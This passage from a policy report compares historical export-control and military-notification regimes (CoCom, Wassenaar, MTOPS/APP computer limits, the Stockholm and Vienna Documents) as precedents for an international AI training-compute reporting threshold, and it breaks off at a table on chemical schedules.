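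The members often disagreed about how much to control. When it was most confrontational, the United States wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy. European members, which traded more with the East, preferred to restrict only goods that contributed directly and significantly to military power. They accepted the system because they shared an adversary with the United States, and because the United States could link its military aid to their cooperation on exports.

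Both reasons had weakened by the early 1990s. Evans writes that many members were keen to end American dominance over their exports but still wanted to keep common lists and share information. The 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995, along with Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. A veto over individual sales would have been hard to keep with Russia as a member, since Russia and the United States could have blocked each other's exports.

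Under the Initial Elements, each state alone decides whether to approve an export, and the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Even on these terms, the members could not reach consensus at the first Plenary in April 1996. They suspended the meeting until July, when 33 founding states adopted the text.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes the change differently, writing in *Wassenaar Arrangement* that the new arrangement has no veto over revisions to the lists. The Initial Elements, however, require consensus for all decisions, so a member can still keep an item off the common list. It can't stop another member from selling a listed item.

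The founders thus gained a wider membership by asking less of each member. Proposals for AI involve a similar choice. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let an international agency hold up or refuse a training run, which is closer to CoCom's power over exports. A reporting duty would be closer to Wassenaar's notices, and a state could accept it without giving anyone else control over its developers.

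### The other three regimes

Three more specialised regimes cover the technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could deliver them. They also decide by consensus and leave licensing to their members, but their procedures are simpler. The details below come mainly from Evans, so some of the membership figures are from 2014.

| Regime | What it covers | Membership | Decision rule | How members revise the list |
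|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 33 founders in 1996; 42 in 2025 | Consensus | Yearly cycle with about 60 proposals |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | 46 in 2014 | Consensus | Occasional changes, then a full review in 2010–2013 |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 15 at the first meeting in 1985; 40 in 2014, plus the European Commission | Consensus | Up to about a dozen proposals a year, with no standard form |
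| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | 7 founders in 1987 | Consensus | A few to a dozen proposals a year; none may return after two years without agreement |

The missile regime has the simplest numerical threshold. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The seven founders set these figures with nuclear missiles in mind, and the regime has kept them since.

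The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most encouraging precedent for agreement among rivals, because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Between 2010 and 2013 its technical experts met nine times, for about a week each time, and considered around 120 proposals, of which members approved 54. According to Evans, commercial concerns never prevented them from resolving a proposal.

But they had less money at stake. Evans points out that controls on most technology for weapons of mass destruction only marginally affect a country's economy, whereas Wassenaar's dual-use entries can affect a significant share of its exports. AI is much closer to the dual-use entries. A reporting duty would at least let developers continue their work, so it should meet less commercial resistance than an export licence for the same technology.

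### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control some of the tools used for hacking and surveillance. The controls concerned intrusion software, which gets past a device's defences to extract data or make the device run an outsider's instructions. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, they covered the hardware and software platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

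On 20 May 2015, the bureau proposed a rule to put the entry into US law. It received hundreds of public comments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *BIS interim final rule* (2021). Critics argued that the controls were too broad and would hinder legitimate security research and the response to attacks, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Bureau of Industry Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) recounts. A company that tests its clients' defences, for example, uses many of the same techniques as an attacker, and a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign manufacturer may need to explain how someone could exploit it.

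The bureau withdrew the proposal. Congress called senior officials to testify and pressed the administration to renegotiate the international text, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware*. In March 2016 the US government accepted that renegotiation was necessary. It could delay its own rule indefinitely, but it couldn't change the common entry without the consent of every other member, including those content with it.

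Members revised the controls at their 2017 meeting, and the United States adopted the revisions in an interim rule in October 2021 (Wilson Sonsini, *Intrusion Preclusion*, 2021). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Cybersecurity Export Controls* (2021) lists exclusions for incident response and for software limited to basic updates. The bureau also created a licence exception for exports to most countries, though DLA Piper thought the detailed conditions would limit it to a narrow set of transactions. The bureau then moved the start date from 19 January to 7 March 2022 (International Trade Insights, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

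The dispute also delayed a control on systems for monitoring internet traffic, which members had agreed to in 2013 as well. Steptoe notes that this part drew fewer objections, but US exporters had to wait for the same 2021 rule to learn how it would apply to them.

The American delegation had agreed to the 2013 text in Vienna. The delay came from people outside the negotiations who would have to apply the definition in their daily work. A compute threshold could face similar trouble if governments agreed on 10^26 FLOP and only then learned how developers count synthetic data or repeated fine-tuning. But very few companies train models at that scale, so governments could consult nearly all of them before signing. The 2013 negotiators had no comparably short list of the security researchers their text might affect.

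### What consensus buys and what it costs

Under consensus, no government has to enforce an entry adopted over its objection, so every member has a reason to defend the result. This matters a great deal in an arrangement without penalties or an enforcement body. Consensus also makes joining less risky. Russia could join an arrangement with NATO countries in 1996 knowing they couldn't outvote it, and the United States would want the same assurance in any body where China and its partners had a majority.

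The same protection allows a single government to hold up a change that all the others support, even without a technical reason. Members also have an incentive to settle for wording vague enough for each to interpret differently. This secures agreement in Vienna but postpones the dispute until national officials try to apply the text.

Consensus also makes an agreed entry hard to change. Wassenaar's lists have no general expiry date. Members sometimes attach a validity note, which makes an entry lapse unless they renew it, but Evans found only three in force in 2012. Without such a note, an outdated number remains until every member agrees to replace it. Even the fastest revision takes about a year, and at the rate MIRI's team cites, the training compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by about two-thirds in that time.

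## How did states agree numerical limits for computers before?

Governments have agreed on numerical limits for computing power several times since the 1980s, always to control exports. CoCom's members did so first, then the United States and Japan, and later the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The limits applied to the speed of computers that a company could sell abroad without special approval, not to the total operations in a training run. Governments had to revise both the limits and the units as computers improved.

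### CoCom's limit of 48

In July 1984, after talks in Paris, CoCom's 15 members agreed on new limits for computer sales to the Soviet bloc. They set the ceiling at a processing data rate of 48 million bits per second. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) reports that this allowed 50% more computing power than before, so the old ceiling would have been about 32 million.

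The members lifted export controls on the Apple II and most other popular personal computers, and probably on some models in IBM's larger 4300 family, which gave computer makers more customers. In the same deal, they banned exports of the designs and know-how for making computers, which gave the Pentagon a wider embargo. US law already restricted such know-how, but no other member had a comparable statute.

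By January 1985, when the agreement came into force, the US Defense and Commerce departments disagreed about what the figure of 48 meant. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, reported that Defense officials called it a "red line", beyond which CoCom had effectively banned the sale of mainframes. Commerce officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line, and they described the figure as "a de facto informal threshold that touches off intensified scrutiny".

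Both departments accepted that a sale at 48 or above needed the consent of all 15 members. They were less sure about computers between 28 and 48. CoCom would review those sales for 30 days and lean towards approval if the buyer was suitable. Defense thought that any member's objection would stop the sale, but a Commerce official told Mann that he didn't know on what grounds a member could object, or whether an objection was a veto. For computers between 5 and 15, each government would decide for itself and report its companies' sales to CoCom each month.

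An AI agreement could avoid this quarrel by stating that a training run above the threshold triggers a report and nothing else. CoCom's trouble with wording would be harder to avoid. The 1984 text treated a computer differently if it was "embedded" in other equipment or "ruggedized" for harsh conditions, and it defined these terms without numbers. One Commerce official warned that industry might not build anything that met the definition of an embedded computer, which would leave that exemption unused. American companies had long complained that their government interpreted CoCom's rules more strictly than its allies did. The Commerce Department therefore planned to study the allies' monthly shipping reports to see whether they were interpreting the new text more loosely.

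### The arrangement between the United States and Japan

CoCom controlled sales only to Communist countries, but a supercomputer could also help a country outside the Soviet bloc design nuclear weapons or missiles. In the 1980s, nearly all supercomputers came from the United States and Japan. The two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries, and they later revised the arrangement several times (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

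In June 1991 the White House (1991) announced that talks had led the two governments to define a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The operations were "theoretical" because officials calculated the figure from a machine's design instead of measuring its speed in use. Each government would consult the other before each sale to a country that raised security concerns, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most American supercomputers went to Western Europe and Japan, so the strictest procedure affected a small part of the trade. The two governments also hoped to include several European countries where companies were starting to make supercomputers.

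Ordinary computers were already catching up with the limits. In its *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), a panel of the US National Academies looked at an earlier American threshold of 100 million floating-point operations per second. Experts expected desktop computers to pass it that year, which would raise the number of sites officials had to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The panel wanted to keep controls on the most powerful machines. It suggested setting the limit at a fixed percentage of the fastest computers' speed, so that it would rise without a new negotiation, but the governments kept fixed numbers.

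In 1993 the United States raised its threshold under the arrangement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested at this and raised its own threshold only to 1,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Even 1,500 was nearly eight times the 1991 figure, so Japan had accepted most of the increase. But for a time the world's two main suppliers applied different definitions of a supercomputer.

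The arrangement's limit was still 1,500 MTOPS in late 1995. *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reported that American companies accused Japan of delaying a further increase to protect its own manufacturers from stronger US competitors. A low limit hurts the company with the most customers abroad, so a government can support a low limit for commercial reasons while citing security. In December the Commerce Department said it had settled the matter with Japan and would go ahead with looser rules. It would not say whether Japan had adopted the new American policy or the two sides had reached some other solution.

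### The limit rises from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

By December 1995, the countries negotiating what became the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on most of its control list, but Odessey named computers among the few items still in dispute. The founding members kept MTOPS as their unit, and by 2005 they controlled computers from 190,000 MTOPS upwards. American licensing rules roughly show how quickly the limits changed, although they did not always match the common list. Under President Clinton's 1995 policy, the United States divided the world into tiers. Companies could sell any computer to Western Europe or Japan without an individual licence. Sales to a third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a licence if the computer exceeded the levels listed below.

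| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In a little over six years, the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite press reports that a commercial product prompted the last increase. A single Intel Itanium processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000. The new limit let American companies sell that server to China.

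The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, objected to this way of choosing numbers. It found that officials had based the increases on how widely companies could already sell computers of a given speed. They had not worked out which military uses they wanted to prevent, and neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable". The complaint had some merit, because designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, had used a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and a computer that could design a fighter in 1990 could still do so in 2002. But by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit based on the needs of aircraft designers would have covered ordinary office computers.

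Stanford researchers Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had described this problem in 1995 in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for control because high-performance computers were spreading and their uses were changing. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the study recommended upper and lower thresholds tied to militarily important applications, and asked governments to recognise that they could not control some technologies. A government that follows this advice needs a limit low enough to cover the dangerous uses and high enough to exclude machines that anyone can buy. No such limit exists if mass-market machines become fast enough for the dangerous uses.

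Congress also made the American limit slower to change. A law passed in 1997 required the president to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months before raising the limit for the third tier. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000. Officials sometimes overlooked related numbers elsewhere in the rules. One provision, which exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a separate duty to notify Congress, remained in the rules until 2006. By then the general limit was so far above 500 MTOPS that the exemption no longer covered any controlled computer.

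### Clusters

A limit on each machine works only if buyers can't get the same result from several smaller ones. By the 1990s commercial users were commonly linking ordinary computers into clusters to share a calculation. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese buyers were combining less powerful American computers in this way. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that clustering weakened the controls even if governments could still restrict the largest single machines.

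Officials considered controlling the switches, cables and interface cards that join computers together. American companies told the General Accounting Office that only some of the most advanced network equipment could be controlled, because other countries sold the rest cheaply. The United States did forbid exporters to use its licence exemption when they knew the buyer would combine the computers to exceed the limit. The rule applied only if the exporter knew of this plan, and a buyer could purchase from several exporters.

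In 2000 and 2001, the General Accounting Office, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, each published a review that recommended abandoning MTOPS. They disagreed about what should replace it. The Center doubted that any single number could measure a system made of linked computers, and wanted to end the controls on computer hardware. The Defense Science Board thought controls on software would work better.

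A training-compute threshold avoids the basic weakness because it counts operations on every machine used in a run. A developer that splits 10^26 FLOP evenly across ten data centres has still used 10^26 FLOP. However, an inspector who looked at only one data centre would see a tenth of the total, so a government would still need to know which machines had worked on the same model.

### Why MTOPS gave the wrong ranking

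By the early 2000s, officials objected to what MTOPS measured as well as to its use on single machines. In 2004 the US Defense and Energy departments, which bought supercomputers for weapons research, assessed their needs and tested how well different machines performed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reports the results in the rule that replaced MTOPS.

The departments cared most about vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers. These were often expensive and built to order, and were particularly good at some calculations used in defence research. Large clusters of cheap processors could reach a similar MTOPS figure but do much less of that work. Under an MTOPS limit, a cluster of standard parts therefore counted the same as a machine with much greater military value.

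MTOPS also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which use fewer bits and are less precise. Makers of ordinary processors had added circuits for this arithmetic to handle sound and video. These circuits did little for scientific work, but they could make a computer's MTOPS rating overstate its scientific ability by up to a factor of two. Companies also found the formula complicated to apply to newer designs.

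Experts had been suggesting replacements since 1999. Some wanted to count processors, but the computer industry had no single definition of a processor. Others wanted to include the speed of a computer's memory or internal connections, which would have required manufacturers to disclose more confidential information. Governments needed a measure that a company could calculate from information it was willing to disclose.

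### The agreement of December 2005

Governments had used the old unit for more than a decade when the United States and Japan, which had quarrelled over the supercomputer limit in 1993, jointly proposed its replacement. At Wassenaar's April 2005 meeting, the United States proposed a control level of 0.75 in the new unit, and the Experts Group set up a technical working group on supercomputers. The working group recommended the new unit in September, and the Plenary adopted both the unit and the level in December.

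The new measure is Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP. It counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, at the highest speed the computer could theoretically reach. It then weights that speed by type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors.

Speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A one-teraflop vector computer scores 0.9 WT, above the 0.75 limit, so an exporter needed a licence to sell it to a country like China. A non-vector computer of the same speed scores 0.3 WT and needed no licence. Before weighting, the limit was about 0.83 teraflops for vector computers and 2.5 for the rest.

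The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that officials chose the weights by comparing how the two types performed on a range of applications and on a standard speed test, and it calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. The weights build a judgement about military usefulness into the unit. A count of training operations includes no such judgement, since an operation spent on a chess program counts as much as one spent on a model that could help design a pathogen.

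Officials based the 0.75 WT limit on which computers the Defense and Energy departments bought, which machines governments could still control, and what countries such as China could build themselves. Chinese clusters already appeared on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. A limit below those clusters' performance would have reduced exporters' sales without keeping the capability from China.

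The members based a separate level for software and technology on what chip manufacturers told them they expected to have in production by the end of 2007. One example, a dual-core Itanium, would score 0.0384 WT, and the members set the basic level at 0.04 WT.

The United States also had several older limits in MTOPS that had no Wassenaar equivalent. To convert one, officials found a chip rated close to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. If states changed how they count training compute, they could use the same method, recalculating the total for a known model near the old threshold and setting the new threshold close to the result.

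According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every computer that had been free of control at 190,000 MTOPS stayed free under the new limit of 0.75 WT, and some faster ones became free as well. The bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90% over the next six months, a drop of only six applications. Very little money was at stake by then. In the 2005 fiscal year the United States had approved 13 such licences, worth about $4.4 million, out of computer exports of $46.5 billion.

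### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

Wassenaar's members have kept the APP metric and repeatedly raised the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records an increase from 8.0 to 12.5 WT, and its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records one from 29 to 70 WT.

| Agreed | Change | In force in the United States | Delay |
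|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT | April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2015 | 8.0 to 12.5 WT | September 2016 | 9 months |
| December 2021 | 29 to 70 WT | March 2023 | 15 months |

The members also raised the limit in December 2009, and the United States took even longer to follow. In September 2010 it adopted most of the other 2009 changes but delayed the one for computers until the president had reported to Congress, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the president sent the report in February 2011. The bureau published the new rule that June in *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). Wassenaar's members agreed to raise the limit again only six months later, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary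 Agreements Implementation* (2012).

The limit rose about 93-fold, from 0.75 WT in 2005 to 70 WT in 2021, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The last increase had much the same reasons as the American one in 2002. Members' companies were building servers with 32 processor sockets that came close to the previous limit of 29 WT and would have passed it with the newest processors. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted these servers for their databases. The members chose 70 WT to leave room for what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "a few years' growth".

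Governments outside the Arrangement can also adopt its unit. Hong Kong is part of China, which is not a member, but its Trade and Industry Department publishes a control list that uses weighted teraflops (WT). As amended in 2025, the list covers software designed for developing or producing computers above 24 WT.

### How an AI chip scores

AI developers now depend on the short-number arithmetic that officials removed from the measure in 2005. Nvidia rates the H100, whose 16-bit speed is about 1,000 teraflops, at about 67 teraflops in the 64-bit format, the only one of the two that APP counts. The chip therefore scores

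0.3 × 67 ≈ 20 WT as a non-vector processor, or 0.9 × 67 ≈ 60 WT as a vector processor.

Both figures are below 70 WT, so a single H100 would be within the limit for computers. If the exporter had to add the chips together, a server with eight of them would exceed the limit, scoring about 160 WT at the lower weight. If APP counted 16-bit arithmetic in the same way as 64-bit, one chip would score about 300 WT.

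Replacing all the 64-bit circuits in an AI chip with more 16-bit ones would make it better at training but reduce its APP score to zero. The American controls on AI chips use a different measure, Total Processing Performance, which takes shorter formats into account. APP still serves its original purpose of finding computers suited to weapons simulation, but it misses AI chips because the dangerous use has changed. A count of training operations gives every operation the same weight whatever its format, so it does not miss training done in shorter formats. However, it assumes that the danger comes from large training runs, and that assumption could also become outdated if developers rely more on inference.

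### Why governments could agree

Only a few companies made the machines that governments most wanted to control. In 1991 the National Academies panel noted that manufacturers built supercomputers by the tens or hundreds, with serial numbers, and that buyers needed the maker's help for years. The United States and Japan, the two allies that settled the supercomputer limit, could cover most of the market between them. Training at 10^26 FLOP is similarly concentrated, but some of the leading AI developers are Chinese, so an AI threshold would need the consent of rival states to have the same coverage.

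The governments also had the same buyers in mind. During the talks that led to Wassenaar, negotiators planned to restrict sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and to the Middle East and South Asia, without naming these places in the text. Odessey quotes an American official telling reporters, "Everyone knows who we're talking about." Under an AI reporting agreement, each state would ask for information about the others and give up information about itself, so the burden would fall on the members rather than on third countries.

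Commercial pressure usually pushed the limits upwards. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from several countries to trace how CoCom's members competed for Chinese customers while cooperating to loosen their shared export controls. In 1968 Britain proposed relaxing the controls on computers for civilian use, and Japan told the United States that it would not accept stricter controls on sales to China. The Americans objected that computers could improve nuclear warheads and missiles. By 1975, of the 42 items that members had controlled more strictly for China than for the Soviet Union, only the computer remained.

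Negotiators could nearly always offer each other higher limits, because companies wanted them and computers kept getting faster. None of the changes described here lowered a limit, and the history of computer controls has no example of rivals, or even allies, agreeing to lower one. An AI reporting threshold would instead begin by adding a duty, and governments might have to lower the threshold later if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

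Finally, negotiators could point to evidence of what other countries had. Anyone could look up the Chinese clusters on the Top500 list, and a manufacturer could show that a foreign competitor sold an equivalent machine. Officials could check these facts themselves, though they might still disagree about what followed from them. States setting an AI threshold would have much less evidence of this kind until the reports began to arrive.

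## How have rival states agreed when to report their own activities?

An AI reporting threshold would require rival states to disclose their own activities, whereas export controls restrict outside buyers. States have agreed to such disclosures before, covering military exercises in Europe, parts of their chemical industries and their trade in heavy weapons. Each time, they had to agree on numerical thresholds for what governments must report.

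### Helsinki: 25,000 troops and no inspectors

In 1975 the United States, Canada and nearly every European state, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. NATO and its rival, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, both held large military exercises. According to the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, governments feared that a rival could use an exercise to launch a surprise attack. Each side therefore had reason to want the other's plans, and could hardly expect to get them without sharing its own.

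Under the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), a state would notify all the others of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before it began. The notice would give the purpose, the countries involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the dates. The Soviet Union needed to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of its territory. Inviting foreign observers was optional, and the arrangement rested "upon a voluntary basis".

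Nobody had a right to check whether states complied. Over the next ten years compliance was "spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

### Stockholm: how the number fell to 13,000

The same 35 states began a second round of talks in Stockholm in January 1984. Within a week, NATO's members proposed longer notice, much lower thresholds, compulsory invitations to observers and inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations, such as a pledge not to use force. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the states spent most of the first 18 months debating what the conference was for. A substantial agreement became likely only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it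 would accept inspections.

The delegates left the threshold almost to the end. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was the main East–West dispute of the last three days. NATO accepted a higher figure than it wanted, and the Soviet side lowered its figure slightly. NATO's military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much. The two sides settled on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks after the delegates had stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their official deadline. The delegates adopted the text on 22 September.

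Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's promise of more openness had helped make a lower number possible, and his ambassador presented the inspection agreement as a step towards that openness. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, also credited NATO's unity in his testimony to Congress (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). The sides were also fairly close by the end. Proposals for an AI threshold are much further apart, so negotiators would probably have to agree on the threshold's purpose before they could bargain over the number in a weekend.

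### What the Stockholm text counted

Either the number of troops or the number of tanks could trigger a notice, but only if the forces were organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Barry told Congress that this condition made the agreement easier to verify. An inspector can more easily recognise the units of a division or count tanks in a field than count 13,000 people spread over the countryside. An AI agreement could similarly combine the total compute used in a training run with something easier to see, such as the number of chips at a site.

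The text set a lower threshold of 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops. The Los Angeles Times attributes the rule on landings to Norway, which faced large Soviet forces across its Arctic border. Some types of force could be dangerous even when small. The revoked US order on AI set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data based on a similar assumption.

Larger exercises required more warning. A state had to announce any exercise with more than 40,000 troops in the previous year's calendar, and any with more than 75,000 about two years ahead. The neutral states had proposed a firm ceiling at five times the notification threshold. The United States opposed it because NATO held bigger exercises than the Warsaw Pact, so a ceiling would have mainly restricted NATO. Requiring long notice instead let both sides keep their largest exercises. For the same reason,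 a country with the biggest AI clusters might agree to give earlier notice of very large training runs even if it would refuse a ban on them.

NATO also refused to include naval and air exercises independent of activities on land, although the Soviet Union wanted them covered. Governments negotiating over AI would probably try to protect their own strengths in the same way, starting with military projects.

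### Inspection without a right of refusal

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) let a state that doubted another's compliance name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36, and a dispute over the reasons for the request could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. Their report went to every participating state, so small countries without spy satellites received the same findings as the superpowers.

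The host could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places, though it was supposed to keep these areas small. It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. In an attached statement, the participants promised not to get round this system by using their right to join alliances. Presumably they worried that allies would inspect one another and use up the quota.

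The agreement contained no fines or other automatic penalties. When a senator asked Barry what would happen after a proven violation, he suggested that the other states might treat some of their own obligations as suspended. In written answers to the commission, US officials had argued that a pattern of deliberate deception would become visible and damage the violator politically. Both answers depend on the violator wanting the agreement to survive.

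Western experts expected the Warsaw Pact to report about 80 exercises a year, 10 to 15 of them large enough to require observers. This was a big change from Helsinki. The inspectors would be looking for tanks and troops, which are visible from an aircraft. They would learn much less from flying over a data centre, because the buildings look the same whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

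### The Vienna Document and smaller armies

In 1990 the participating states put these measures into a new agreement, the Vienna Document, and added an annual exchange of information on their forces and major weapons, which NATO had failed to get at Stockholm. The states revised the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. By 2012 governments had to announce activities with at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at those with at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

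| Agreement | Notice required | Observers | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Above 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | Optional | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | From 17,000 troops | Inspections |
| Vienna Document, as of 2012 | From 9,000 troops, 42 days ahead | From 13,000 troops | Inspections and visits to military units |

Governments opened up less than the lower thresholds suggest. In a 2010 article, the OSCE explains that the 1992 edition lowered the thresholds for observers partly because armies had become smaller. By 2010 most exercises fell below the thresholds, even though better communications had made each unit more effective. The military build-up before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia was dangerous, but it was too small to require an invitation to observers. Each country was also subject to only three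 inspections a year, and governments tended to use them up early.

The article suggested basing the threshold on a reinforced brigade, a much smaller force. A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve.

### Exercises just below the line

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. They declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. *Zapad-2017*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, treats the figure as a way to avoid foreign monitoring and notes that other governments disputed it. In an earlier case, Russia announced 8,000 troops for a 2008 exercise, but Russian sources later put the total at 15,000, according to RUSI.

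Some Western officials suspected that Russia would gather as many as 100,000 people in 2017 but divide them into groups below the threshold. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Aleksander Grushko, rejected this as speculation. DW reported him as saying that Russia would provide observation only if the exercise met the threshold. If the declared figure was true, the rules did not require observation.

The complaint about splitting exercises has continued. The Kyiv Independent reports that Western observers regard several drills held at about the same time as a single exercise. In 2025 Russia ran three other exercises with allied countries alongside Zapad. RFE/RL (2025), a US-funded broadcaster, said this could hide Zapad's true size.

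The dispute is hard to settle because the Stockholm text counts troops towards the same threshold only if they take part in a single activity under a single operational command. A government can therefore put two neighbouring exercises under separate commands and report two smaller numbers. The text also leaves a gap for exercises that begin without warning to the troops. The government need not give advance notice of these, and has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours.

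A compute threshold that applied to each training run separately, like the limits in the draft Article IV, would invite states to do the same by splitting training into smaller runs. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all the training that led to a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built on. A margin of error as wide as the European Commission's 30% would also make figures just below the threshold harder to challenge than Russia's 12,700.

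### What happened to the exchange

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* recounts that the participating states ended an 11-year deadlock in late 2011 by adopting a new edition of the document. They did not lower the main thresholds for exercises, and the following June the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly was considering a resolution that asked governments to do so.

The disagreement soon extended beyond the numbers. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, discusses the proposals for modernising the document alongside Russia's broader military concerns. Russia wanted to link the changes to its overall relations with NATO, while NATO's members wanted to treat the update as a separate matter. Neither side got what it wanted, and the 2011 edition is still the latest.

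Russia kept submitting data for several years after it seized Crimea, although the figures helped Ukraine document the military build-up there. Ukrinform's *1,100 Russian tanks, 330 warplanes along border with Ukraine* uses Russia's own submission to show that Russia had 684 major weapons in Crimea at the start of 2020, about three times as many as in January 2014. States sometimes keep filing reports that can be used against them because they want to keep receiving other states' reports.

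In February 2022 Russian troops gathered in Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. Russian officials denied that it exceeded the Vienna Document's limits, according to The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*. Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia for an explanation, but Russia did not answer. Within days of the exercise's planned end, Russia invaded Ukraine, in part from Belarus. The exercise had served as cover for an attack, the danger the Helsinki signatories had feared in 1975. The notification system did not prevent the invasion, although Russia's failure to answer was a warning.

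Russia stopped supplying its annual data after the invasion, but it still uses the language of the agreement. In 2025 Russia and Belarus reduced their Zapad exercise below the level that requires notification, and Belarus still promised to inform every state and invite observers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise*. Belarus also accused Poland and other NATO states of refusing to clarify the size of their own exercises. Inviting observers to one exercise can't replace the annual exchange, because a government can easily choose which exercise to open and the visit doesn't reveal anything about its other forces.

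In 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed updating the Vienna Document to focus less on equal numbers and more on forces suited to attack, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*. The head of Russia's delegation, meanwhile, blamed Western countries for ending a series of OSCE military agreements, according to Novosti's *ZAPAD SE ZAGLAVLJUJE U MILITARIZACIJI*, a Serbian news report.

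### Chemicals: a lower number for a greater danger

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Because many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses, it requires governments to declare civilian plants that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals in a year. Governments collect the figures from their companies and send them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Of the three arrangements considered here, this is the closest to an AI reporting duty, since private firms do most of the work that governments declare.

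The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by the risk they pose and how widely industry uses them, with a further category for unlisted organic chemicals. The table gives the main thresholds for a year's activity.

| Category | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
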